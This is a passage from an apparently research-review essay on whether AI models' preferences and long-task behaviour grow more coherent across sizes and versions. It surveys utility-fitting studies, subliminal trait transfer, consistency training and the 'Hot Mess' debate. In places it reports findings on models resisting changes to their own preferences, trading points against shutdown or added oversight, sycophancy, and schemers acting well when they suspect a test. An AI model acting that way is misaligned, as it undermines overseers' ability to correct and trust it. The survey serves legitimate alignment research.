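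The limit is less strict than it first looked. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small student models on number lists and counted those that preferred the chosen animal more strongly than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
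| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between unrelated models therefore exists, but it is usually tiny. It was more dependable when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, and the preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The signal was also less hidden, because the student saw the teacher's probabilities for animal names. Removing those probabilities greatly reduced the transfer in related tests.

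The effect is fragile even between copies of one model. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student's answers mentioned wolves 50% of the time, up from 9%, when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but only 13% of the time with an empty prompt. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on, though Tang and colleagues found it in one small model trained that way.

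These experiments transferred a liking for an animal, a tree or a colour. Coherence is a relation among many preferences, so it might not transfer as easily. The experiments do show that a trait can pass to a successor even though no developer chose it and no filter on the data would catch it. If coherence can pass this way, it should do so mainly between updates of the same model. A rival model trained on Alder's published answers would pick up Alder's visible habits and probably little else.

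### Telling selection from design

If each new version of a product is more consistent than the last, developers may simply have trained it to be. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) observes that developers and researchers increasingly train models directly for coherence.

One is consistency training. Irpan and colleagues ask a model a plain question and record its answer. They then add an irrelevant cue, such as the user's mistaken opinion, and train the model to give the same answer anyway. This reduced sycophancy in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without any competition between variants. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds two new training methods and extends the approach to four more kinds of failure.

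The other method is character training. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, such as a sarcastic one and a loving one. They trained three small models from different companies to fit each character, first on a teacher model's examples and then on the models' descriptions of themselves. To measure the result, they repeatedly had a model choose which of two traits from a list of about 150 to display, and used the choices to score each trait.

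After training, the scores were much further apart. This suggests that the models' choices became more coherent as well as stronger, because a model with circular preferences would give every trait about the same score. The three models also became more alike, with the average correlation between their rankings rising from 0.44 to 0.87. A single round of deliberate training produced these changes without customers or rivals, so similar convergence among three competing products over two years would not be enough to show that the market caused it.

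Developers can also design against what users reward. After April 2025, OpenAI set out to make its models less sycophantic, even though the number of people who came back each day was still a measure of success. In January 2026, it rewrote GPT-5.2 Instant's default system prompt to make the model more conversational. This changed the personality without a new model, and the change was directed even if complaints prompted it.

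The missing evidence is mostly about models that nobody outside the companies has used. Suppose a model called Birch reverses itself four times per task. Its maker trains five candidates to replace it, which average 2.5 reversals, and releases one with 2. Redesign then accounts for 1.5 of the improvement and the choice among candidates for 0.5, the same split the Price equation makes. Someone who saw only the released models would know the total improvement but not how much came from each source. OpenAI's post-mortem on the April update includes no scores for the candidates that HH beat.

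The reasons for dropping a candidate matter as much as its scores. If Birch's maker rejected one because its tasks cost too much, it selected for lower cost, and consistency may have risen as a side effect. If the candidate failed a consistency test, the maker selected for consistency directly. If the candidate was lost because its training run crashed, that is not evidence of selection for either trait. Researchers with access to the rejected models could also give them preference tests that didn't exist at the time. If the rejected models were as consistent as released models of equal skill, selection among candidates would not explain a rise in consistency.

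A rough calculation suggests that choosing among finished candidates has a limited effect. If the candidates' reversal rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 per task, keeping the most consistent of five would lower the rate by about 0.6 on average. Keeping the one users like best would lower it by less than 0.2, if users' liking has a correlation of 0.3 with consistency. However, OpenAI also tests many small adjustments to its training process separately before combining them. Each adjustment that engineers keep or drop is also a variant, and there may be hundreds, so a useful record would have to include them.

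Experiments could resolve some of the remaining uncertainty. A developer could train the same base model with and without its consistency exercises and see how much of the rise in consistency disappears. It could also check whether consistency began to rise before anyone trained for it.

Showing that customers select for coherence would require following the same buyers from one release to the next. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that an older Qwen model was still in use after its successors came out, but notes that a single snapshot can't establish why. Retirement dates are a poor substitute, since OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 while people were still willing to pay for it. For a few days everyone in ChatGPT had to use GPT-5, and then paying users could go back to GPT-4o. OpenAI could check whether users who gave the model long jobs stayed with GPT-5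 more often than those who mostly chatted. If they did, and if they stayed because GPT-5 contradicted itself less rather than because it was more skilled, that would be direct evidence of customers selecting for coherence.

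## Whether preferences grow more consistent across model sizes and versions

Researchers can test whether models have become more coherent without access to companies' private records, though those records would help explain why. Anyone who can query two models can offer both the same choices and compare the answers. Several groups have done this since early 2025, mostly with models of different sizes. Few have compared one release with the next, which is the comparison needed to measure change across generations.

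### How researchers turn choices into a ranking

In a typical test, researchers ask a model to choose between two outcomes, labelled A and B, by replying with one letter. Answers vary between attempts and can depend on which outcome comes first, so researchers repeat the question several times in each order. They then look for a single set of utilities that would explain how often the model picked each outcome.

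Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, the paper that started this line of work, use a Thurstonian model. It treats the value of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the AI model picks x over y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(d) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below d. If two means are far apart, the choice is nearly certain. If they are close, it varies.

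Suppose a model chooses a kayak over a bicycle 16 times out of 20, and a bicycle over a tent 14 times out of 20. Suppose also that every variance is ½, so the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1. Since Φ(0.84) is 80% and Φ(0.52) is 70%, the kayak's mean must be 0.84 above the bicycle's, and the bicycle's 0.52 above the tent's. The kayak's mean is therefore 1.36 above the tent's, and Φ(1.36) is 91%. So even without data comparing the two directly, the fitted ranking predicts that the model will choose the kayak over the tent about 18 times out of 20.

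If the model does so, one ranking explains its choices on all three pairs. If it instead picks the tent 14 times out of 20, its choices form a cycle, and changing the utilities only moves the wrong prediction to another pair. With hundreds of outcomes, researchers set some pairs aside, fit the utilities to the rest and count how many choices on the set-aside pairs the utilities predict correctly.

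### The claim that coherence grows with capability

Mazeika and colleagues described 500 outcomes, from receiving a ceramic mug to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models, 18 of them open, which of two outcomes they preferred, and repeated the question ten times in each order for every pair chosen. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, all of which now have successors. The researchers compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

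| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Share of unseen choices that one ranking predicts | 0.76 |
| Error in treating a gamble as the average of its outcomes' utilities | −0.87 |
| Share of open-ended answers that name the highest-ranked option | 0.87 |
| Acceptance of future changes to the model's own preferences | −0.64 |

Utilities fitted to some of GPT-4o's choices predicted 92.0% of its other choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. The share of three-option groups with cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, fell below 1% in the largest models. Random choice would produce cycles in about a quarter of groups.

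For the second measure, the researchers offered gambles such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each gamble from the model's choices, then compared it with the average utility of the gamble's outcomes. The two would be equal for an expected utility maximiser. More capable models had smaller gaps between them, including for uncertain events such as elections, where the prompt gave no odds. But these models may be better at handling probabilities, which would reduce the gap even if their preferences were no more consistent.

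The models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The rankings therefore predict more than one-letter answers, but naming a painting does not show that a model is goal-directed.

The last measure comes closer to testing for lasting goals. Mazeika and colleagues described to each model futures in which its preference between two outcomes had flipped. More capable models more strongly preferred small flips to large ones. The researchers add that this does not show that current models resist attempts to change them.

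*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility fit on seven newer models, with outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fits predicted 94.4% of unseen choices on average and never less than 88.9%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored 93.6%, and the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 93.4%. Recent models score so close to the maximum that this test is of little use for detecting any further trend.

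### Ties, order and wording

Forcing a model to choose can produce a ranking it would otherwise decline to give. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from different countries, with and without a neutral answer. GPT-4o ranked the countries when it had to choose, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found, but consistently valued the lives equally when it could answer neutrally. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright, and they regard the pattern across many forced choices as more revealing. Training may well have taught GPT-4o the neutral answer, but the forced answers might still reflect only a weak preference that would rarely matter when the model has other ways to respond.

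When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models reply that they had an equal preference or that it depends, these neutral replies made up between 48% and 100% of their stated preferences. This particularly weakens the claim that preferences become more complete as models grow, which Mazeika and colleagues infer partly from larger models choosing more decisively. They measured decisiveness only where a model had to choose.

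Order effects are another worry. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues reply that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as a 50–50 split, and they show that this makes the utilities much better at predicting unseen choices. In one of their examples, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it had a real preference when the sum was $10,000 or $1,000.

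That is good evidence that preferences exist despite the habit, but it doesn't distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences. An offer of $3,100 might have done so, but a jump to $10,000 is too large.

The order effect also complicates the trend with size. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that, in hotel choices, Llama 3.2 3B always took the first option, Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards it, and GPT-4o showed little or no such bias. A model that ignores what the options are has no measurable preferences. Among the least capable models, part of the rise in coherence therefore reflects a growing ability to do the test.

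Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels and phrasing, and after long stretches of unrelated software work. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations, but the team tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the results don't show whether stability grows with capability. Changing the model's role may matter more than adding typing errors. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment setting shifts its ranking of countries.

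GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve tasks, from writing a poem to planning sabotage at nuclear plants. Each model liked and disliked the same tasks whether it answered freely or in a fixed format, but the strength of its ratings changed a good deal with the format. This was partly because both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked when they were allowed to refuse. The ratings for pairs of tasks roughly followed the sum of the ratings for the individual tasks. But Haiku preferred many single tasks to doing nothing, and preferred doing nothing to sequences of those same tasks. That would be odd for an agent that simply liked the tasks, but not for one that also disliked long jobs.

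### One ranking or several

Fitting one ranking with some random variation assumes that the remaining inconsistencies are noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that assumption on seven open models. If choices come from one ranking plus independent noise, and A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. If the higher rate is 80%, for example, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 75% would break this rule without forming a cycle.

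The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Chawla and colleagues found more violations of transitivity than noise could explain, even when they kept the wording and order constant. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

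They suggest that a model holds several rankings, each consistent, and draws on different ones for different answers. In the same way, Xu, Yusuf and Zoe's board had cyclic preferences although each director's were consistent. A mixture of rankings often predicted choices better than a single ranking did. Mixing can't be the whole explanation, since a single ranking was enough to predict Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas, and the model still violated the rule more than noise would explain.

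These violations are compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. Their options included mugs, kayaks and asteroid strikes, so most pairs were easy to compare, and easy comparisons seldom produce cycles. A set of fifty jokes, or of fifty people in the path of a car, contains many more pairs that are hard to rank.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the sizes of preferences are consistent. Suppose an assistant estimates that its user would pay $200 for one hotel room and $150 for another. If both rooms have the same listed price, it should also estimate that the user would become indifferent between them if the better room's price rose by $50. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. The answers disagreed by large amounts, mostly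 between the two kinds of question, and averaging over repeated attempts did not remove the disagreement. The models were estimating a user's preferences, not their own, but an assistant relies on such estimates when it shops for somebody.

### Making one option better, step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that almost any fixed set of choices will fit some utility function fairly well. They ask whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a generator to a bicycle should also prefer a better generator to the bicycle.

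They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder from worst to best. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, 100 ladders remained. Each model compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, which gave one curve for each ladder and statement, or 3,000 per model. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the steps improve. A curve with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% fails because the rate drops from 50% to 48%.

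Across 16 model configurations, the closest curve without dips explained most of the variation in win rates (an average R² of 0.932), but only 59.5% of curves passed. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time.

Each curve fails if it dips at any of six steps, so a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a dip at only about one step in twelve if dips occurred independently. That is still more inconsistency than one would expect from a 92% fit or a 1% rate of cycles.

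| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Larger models were not reliably more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both settings, and the old, small Llama 3.1 8B reached 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that training small models to imitate large ones makes the small models more coherent, but they did not test this. Letting a model reason before answering helped in five of the six pairs, and it helped the smallest model most.

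Flat curves complicate both results, because a model that prefers every generator on the ladder to an asteroid strike passes even if the generators' quality has no effect on its choices. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate but also unusually flat curves, only 58.0% of which had a statistically reliable upward trend when it was reasoning. In the three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the pass rate but lowered the share of curves with a reliable trend, from 86.1% to 76.8% for Nano. Some of the gain may therefore come from more lopsided choices rather than greater sensitivity to quality.

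The lowest score, 10.1%, belongs to GLM-4.5 before it was trained to be an assistant. The finished model of the same generation scored 69 points higher, but this comparison exaggerates the change because Ajayi and colleagues measured the two models' preferences differently. They used exact probabilities for the base model, so even the smallest dip counted as a failure, and 20 answers for the finished model, where tiny dips tend to disappear.

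### Choices with costs and deadlines

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they could choose 1, 2 or 3 to earn that many points, and told them to earn as many as possible. In five scenarios, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as being shut down, deleted or placed under more human oversight, at an intensity from 0 to 10. In the sixth, choosing 2 earned the model free time. Each model played 50 times at every intensity.

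Choices varied significantly with intensity in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario. Mikaelson and colleagues judged that only five showed a clear trade-off, either a smooth change or a clean switch at some threshold, and that 26 showed none. They also ran a version in which the prompt announced the final round, when a model could gain nothing by protecting its ability to score later. The results did not fit a simple strategy of protecting that ability.

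Gemini 1.5 Pro did not respond to intensity in any scenario, but a model that makes no trade-off isn't necessarily incoherent. A player who cares only about points would choose 3 every time and be fully coherent. The ladder test has the opposite flaw, because an unresponsive model passes it. Scores could therefore rise on one measure and fall on the other even if the models' preferences were equally orderly.

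*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a question with a right answer. A model chooses between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. If the money is needed within one to five years, only the smaller sum arrives in time. Of the 30 models tested, only frontier models such as the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini chose the smaller sum 95–100% of the time. Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of its position in the prompt.

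The smaller Claude models scored high by following a simple two-way rule that failed at longer deadlines. They resemble the version of Birch 2 that has only separate habits. A model's skill also affects its score, since a weak model may misread the deadline.

### Separating size, version and reasoning

| Study | Models | Measure | By size or capability | By version | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
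| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 | Fit of one ranking, cycles, gambles | Rises | Mixed in with capability | Not tested |
| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | 7 | Fit of one ranking | High throughout | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chawla and colleagues | 7 | Number of rankings needed | No clear trend | Mixed, and sizes differ | Not tested |
| Ajayi and colleagues | 16 configurations | Strict order on ladders | No steady rise | Not tested | Rises in 5 of 6 pairs |
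| Mikaelson and colleagues | 8 | Response to a growing cost or reward | Not tested | Mostly rises, with one fall | Not tested |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | 30 | Choices that can meet a deadline | Highest in frontier models | Not separated | Not separated |

A small model and a large one from the same release belong to one generation, so comparing them provides evidence about selection only if coherence is correlated with capability. The ladder results make that correlation look less reliable than Mazeika and colleagues' results did.

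Reasoning is a setting that a company can switch on without training a new model and a customer can switch off to save money. Its effect across model generations would depend on which setting buyers pay for. Charging per token could work against coherence, much as it worked against accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market.

Mikaelson and colleagues come closest to running the same test on successive versions of models across several product lines. Their results give these counts of scenarios, out of six, in which each model's choices changed significantly with intensity.

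| Company | Older | Middle | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 0 | GPT-4o: 6 | GPT-5: 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus: 1 | Claude Opus 4.1: 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 5 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0 | | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 6 |

The newest model in each line responded in more scenarios than the oldest, but GPT-5 responded in fewer than GPT-4o, and one of GPT-5's four responses was tiny. Sonnet and Opus are also different classes of model. Since a flat response can be coherent, the table is better evidence that newer models take consequences into account than that their preferences are more coherent.

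For jokes, half-lives and city populations, Chawla and colleagues needed fewer rankings to explain Qwen 3.6 35B's choices than Qwen 2.5 14B's. For the car dilemmas they needed about as many, though two of these eight estimates are unreliable. Gemma 4 31B's choices took fewer rankings to explain than Gemma 3 12B's for the car dilemmas, but about three times as many for jokes. In both families the newer model was more than twice as large, so the version alone may not explain the differences.

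*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compares successive model versions, but it measures how well they match human survey data, not how consistent their preferences are. It gave one fixed panel to Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, all with 70 billion parameters. The two older releases matched the direction of 13 of 14 relationships in the human data, and the newest matched 10. The panel is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that each release improves on the last in every respect.

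The same design would work for coherence, and much of the material already exists. Mazeika and colleagues' list of models includes Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2.5 at 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, as well as Llama 3.1 and 3.3 at 70 billion. Comparing each newer model with the older one of the same size would rule out size as an explanation, and researchers could extend the series to later releases. They would have to include pairs of options that are hard to choose between, because easy pairs leave recent models no room to improve. They should also keep reasoning either on or off for all models, and report how strongly each model responds to its options as well as how consistently it ranks them.

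Even if consistency rose across versions of the same size, the cause would be unclear, because developers now train for consistency directly. Models may also contribute to the rise. Jhaveri and colleagues cite work by Raymond Douglas and colleagues in which models appear to favour coherent identities when these are available. Favouring a coherent identity is different from having coherent preferences. But several Claude models helped write the constitution that shapes their successors, and if models favour coherence when they do this, the next generation could become more coherent even if no customer or developer chose the more coherent of two candidates.

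## Whether models act more consistently on long tasks

A model could rank outcomes without any cycles in its preferences and still switch date libraries four times in one coding job. Fitted utility functions summarise its answers to short questions, but Birch's customers pay for what it does over twenty steps. Researchers study this behaviour either by giving a model the same task many times and comparing the results, or by giving it one long task and seeing whether it finishes.

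### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Statisticians split error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. With squared errors, the parts add up:

average error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a job takes 10 hours, and two models, Alder and Birch, each estimate its length many times. Each model gives one of two estimates, equally often.

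| Model | Estimates (hours) | Average | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Variance ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 13 or 15 | 14 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 6% |
| Birch | 7 or 15 | 11 | 1 | 16 | 17 | 94% |

The two models are equally wrong overall. But Alder's estimates are always about four hours too high, so a customer could correct them by subtracting four hours. Birch's errors mostly cancel out if the customer averages its estimates.

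In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use the term error-incoherence for the measure in the last column, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts. They ask whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. The first kind of failure would appear as bias, and they expect the second to appear as variance.

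### Longer attempts and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about AI risk, such as how they would respond to disconnection. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at every task. They let the frontier models spread probability over several answers, so that a model could express doubt without changing its answer. For the software tasks, they recorded which automated tests the model's code passed.

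Their most robust finding is that the longer a model reasons or the more actions it takes, the more its errors vary between attempts. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate. By contrast, giving the models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So extra reasoning may not be harmful in itself, and attempts that run long without a larger budget may do so because the model had difficulty.

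How error-incoherence changed with model size depended on question difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed flat or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate for all questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

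Hägele and colleagues also tested a task with an exactly defined goal. They trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a curved surface. Each network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. However, each network always took its most likely next step, so the variance comes from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at one task.

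Averaging several answers, or ensembling, reduces variance but not bias. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. Averaging 16 estimates would cut Birch's variance from 16 to 1 and its error from 17 to 2, but would barely change Alder's error. Ensembling works for estimates, but an agent can't average actions that it can't undo, such as deleting a customer's files.

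The paper's last piece of evidence is a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, ran in 2023. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Entries that ranked high for intelligence tended to rank low for coherence. However, the survey recorded the impressions of very few people, and its question about coherence combined two different things: having a single fixed goal and not undermining oneself. A company with forty products, for example, has many goals but may still rarely undermine itself.

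### Whether inconsistent errors show a lack of goals

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) points out that a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question has an error-incoherence of zero. Yet such a model need not be pursuing any goal. Conversely, a model with very low variance and even lower bias has an error-incoherence close to 100%, although it almost never fails and could be extremely good at achieving goals.

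The measure behaves oddly even on an ordinary software test. If a model passes the test in a fraction p of its attempts, its average error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence on that test is therefore

p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p) = p.

On a single test, a model that passes 20% of the time has an error-incoherence of 20%, while a better model that passes 80% of the time has an error-incoherence of 80%. Across many tests the relation is looser, because the tests a model fails most often count for more. But error-incoherence can still rise when a model improves, and the rise doesn't require the model to have lost a goal.

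Bias is just as uncertain a sign that a model has the wrong goal. RobertM objects that a small network that stops short of the lowest point does so because it lacks the ability to get there, not because it has a different goal. He also thinks the paper's abstract gives too much weight to the settings in which larger models scored worse. For example, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions.

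The finding about longer attempts also has a competing explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a short argument could support few wrong answers, but a long argument could support more. Errors would then vary more in longer attempts because of the questions, regardless of the model.

In comments on *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, members of the research team conceded to RobertM that "coherence" had been a confusing name and that parts of their blog post overstated the implications for alignment. One suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence, and note that bias and variance both drop as models grow. Larger models' attempts therefore agree with each other more,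 even when variance makes up a larger share of the remaining error.

In the replies, the team still defends the measure, arguing that a scheming model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want, which would show up as bias. If a model's errors are mostly variance, any unwanted goal it pursues is less likely to persist across copies or over time. This argument is reasonable if the tests give the model an opportunity to pursue the goal. But as RobertM notes, a schemer that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would make only ordinary mistakes during the tests. Variation can also be deliberate. A commenter points out that the best strategy in some games is to randomise, as with the lineage that divides its nests between valley and plateau.

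Failures that look alike in the statistics can have quite different causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* separates losing track of information that appeared early in a task, failing to look for information, and having the wrong values. To tell them apart, it proposes repeating the crucial information just before the decision. If the model then acts well, it had lost track of that information. If it acts well only after it is given a way to ask for more, it had failed to look for information. If it still fails after both changes, wrong values are the most likely explanation. Repeating the information would probably be enough to stop Birch's reversals.

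The split between bias and variance matters for selection mainly because customers can retry. Suppose one assistant has a 50% chance of success on every job, while another always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the other half. A customer who can recognise a failure and try once more gets 75% of jobs done with the first assistant and 50% with the second. Buyers could therefore prefer the less consistent product when retrying is easy, but they lose this reason when mistakes are permanent.

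### Direct tests of goal-directedness

The 2025 block-building tests by Everitt and colleagues compare a model's performance with what its own skills would allow. The models ranked in much the same order across four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully. GPT-4o built a specified arrangement of blocks almost perfectly when that was its whole task, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement.

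Another test measured whether models started again after a tower they were building fell down at a preset height. The models that rebuilt the most were mostly those that had scored high on the main tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. These results don't show what a model would pursue without instructions, because every test gave the model a goal.

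Work from 2026 uses other tasks, so it doesn't extend this ranking to newer models. In the grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B collected a key and opened a door in every run where reaching the goal required it. Rotating or reflecting the grid didn't significantly change its performance. But when two equally short paths led to the goal and one held a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key.

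Arghal and colleagues then trained simple programs to read the model's plans from its internal activity. Before the model reasoned in words, this activity contained information about several future moves and a rough map of the grid. Afterwards, it contained more about the next move and less about the wider plan. The model's actions broadly matched its internal map, so some apparent mistakes may have been sensible moves on a wrong map. The researchers also mention that even frontier models retraced their steps needlessly in grids they could only partly see, which resembles Birch's behaviour.

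Fewer studies let models choose their own goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), five models chose what to practise. Most of them picked easy goals and repeated their previous choice more often than people did, and they favoured whichever goal came first in the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, were not more biased than people towards easy and repeated goals. If a model picks a goal because it is first on the list, reordering the list should be enough to change its choice, so repeated choices may not reflect a persistent goal.

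### The length of tasks that models complete

The clearest trend across versions comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, and the model is typically several times faster.

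| Model | When METR published the figure | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

The latest figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of tasks frontier models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

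Individual time-horizon estimates are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

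The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's long tasks require sustained work because they can't easily be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. An agent that kept undoing its own repairs would rarely finish.

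Suppose a model has the same chance of going irrecoverably off course in each hour of human work a task requires. A horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes then means a 26% chance per hour, and a horizon of 40 hours means a 1.7% chance. Under this simple assumption, OpenAI's newer system would be far better at staying on course.

But GPT-5's failures don't fit a steady rate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, two thirds of its failures came from tasks it never solved. Those failures look more like missing skills, or the same mistake every time, than inconsistency. So some of the growth in time horizons probably reflects new skills, and the horizons alone don't show how much reflects greater consistency.

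The trend is nonetheless strong evidence that newer models can sustain an assigned goal for longer. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that agents still depend on outside instructions and struggle to keep to goals over long interactions. Week-long tasks show how far agents can now get when somebody supplies the goal and a clear test of success. They do worse when success depends on judgement. In METR's update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

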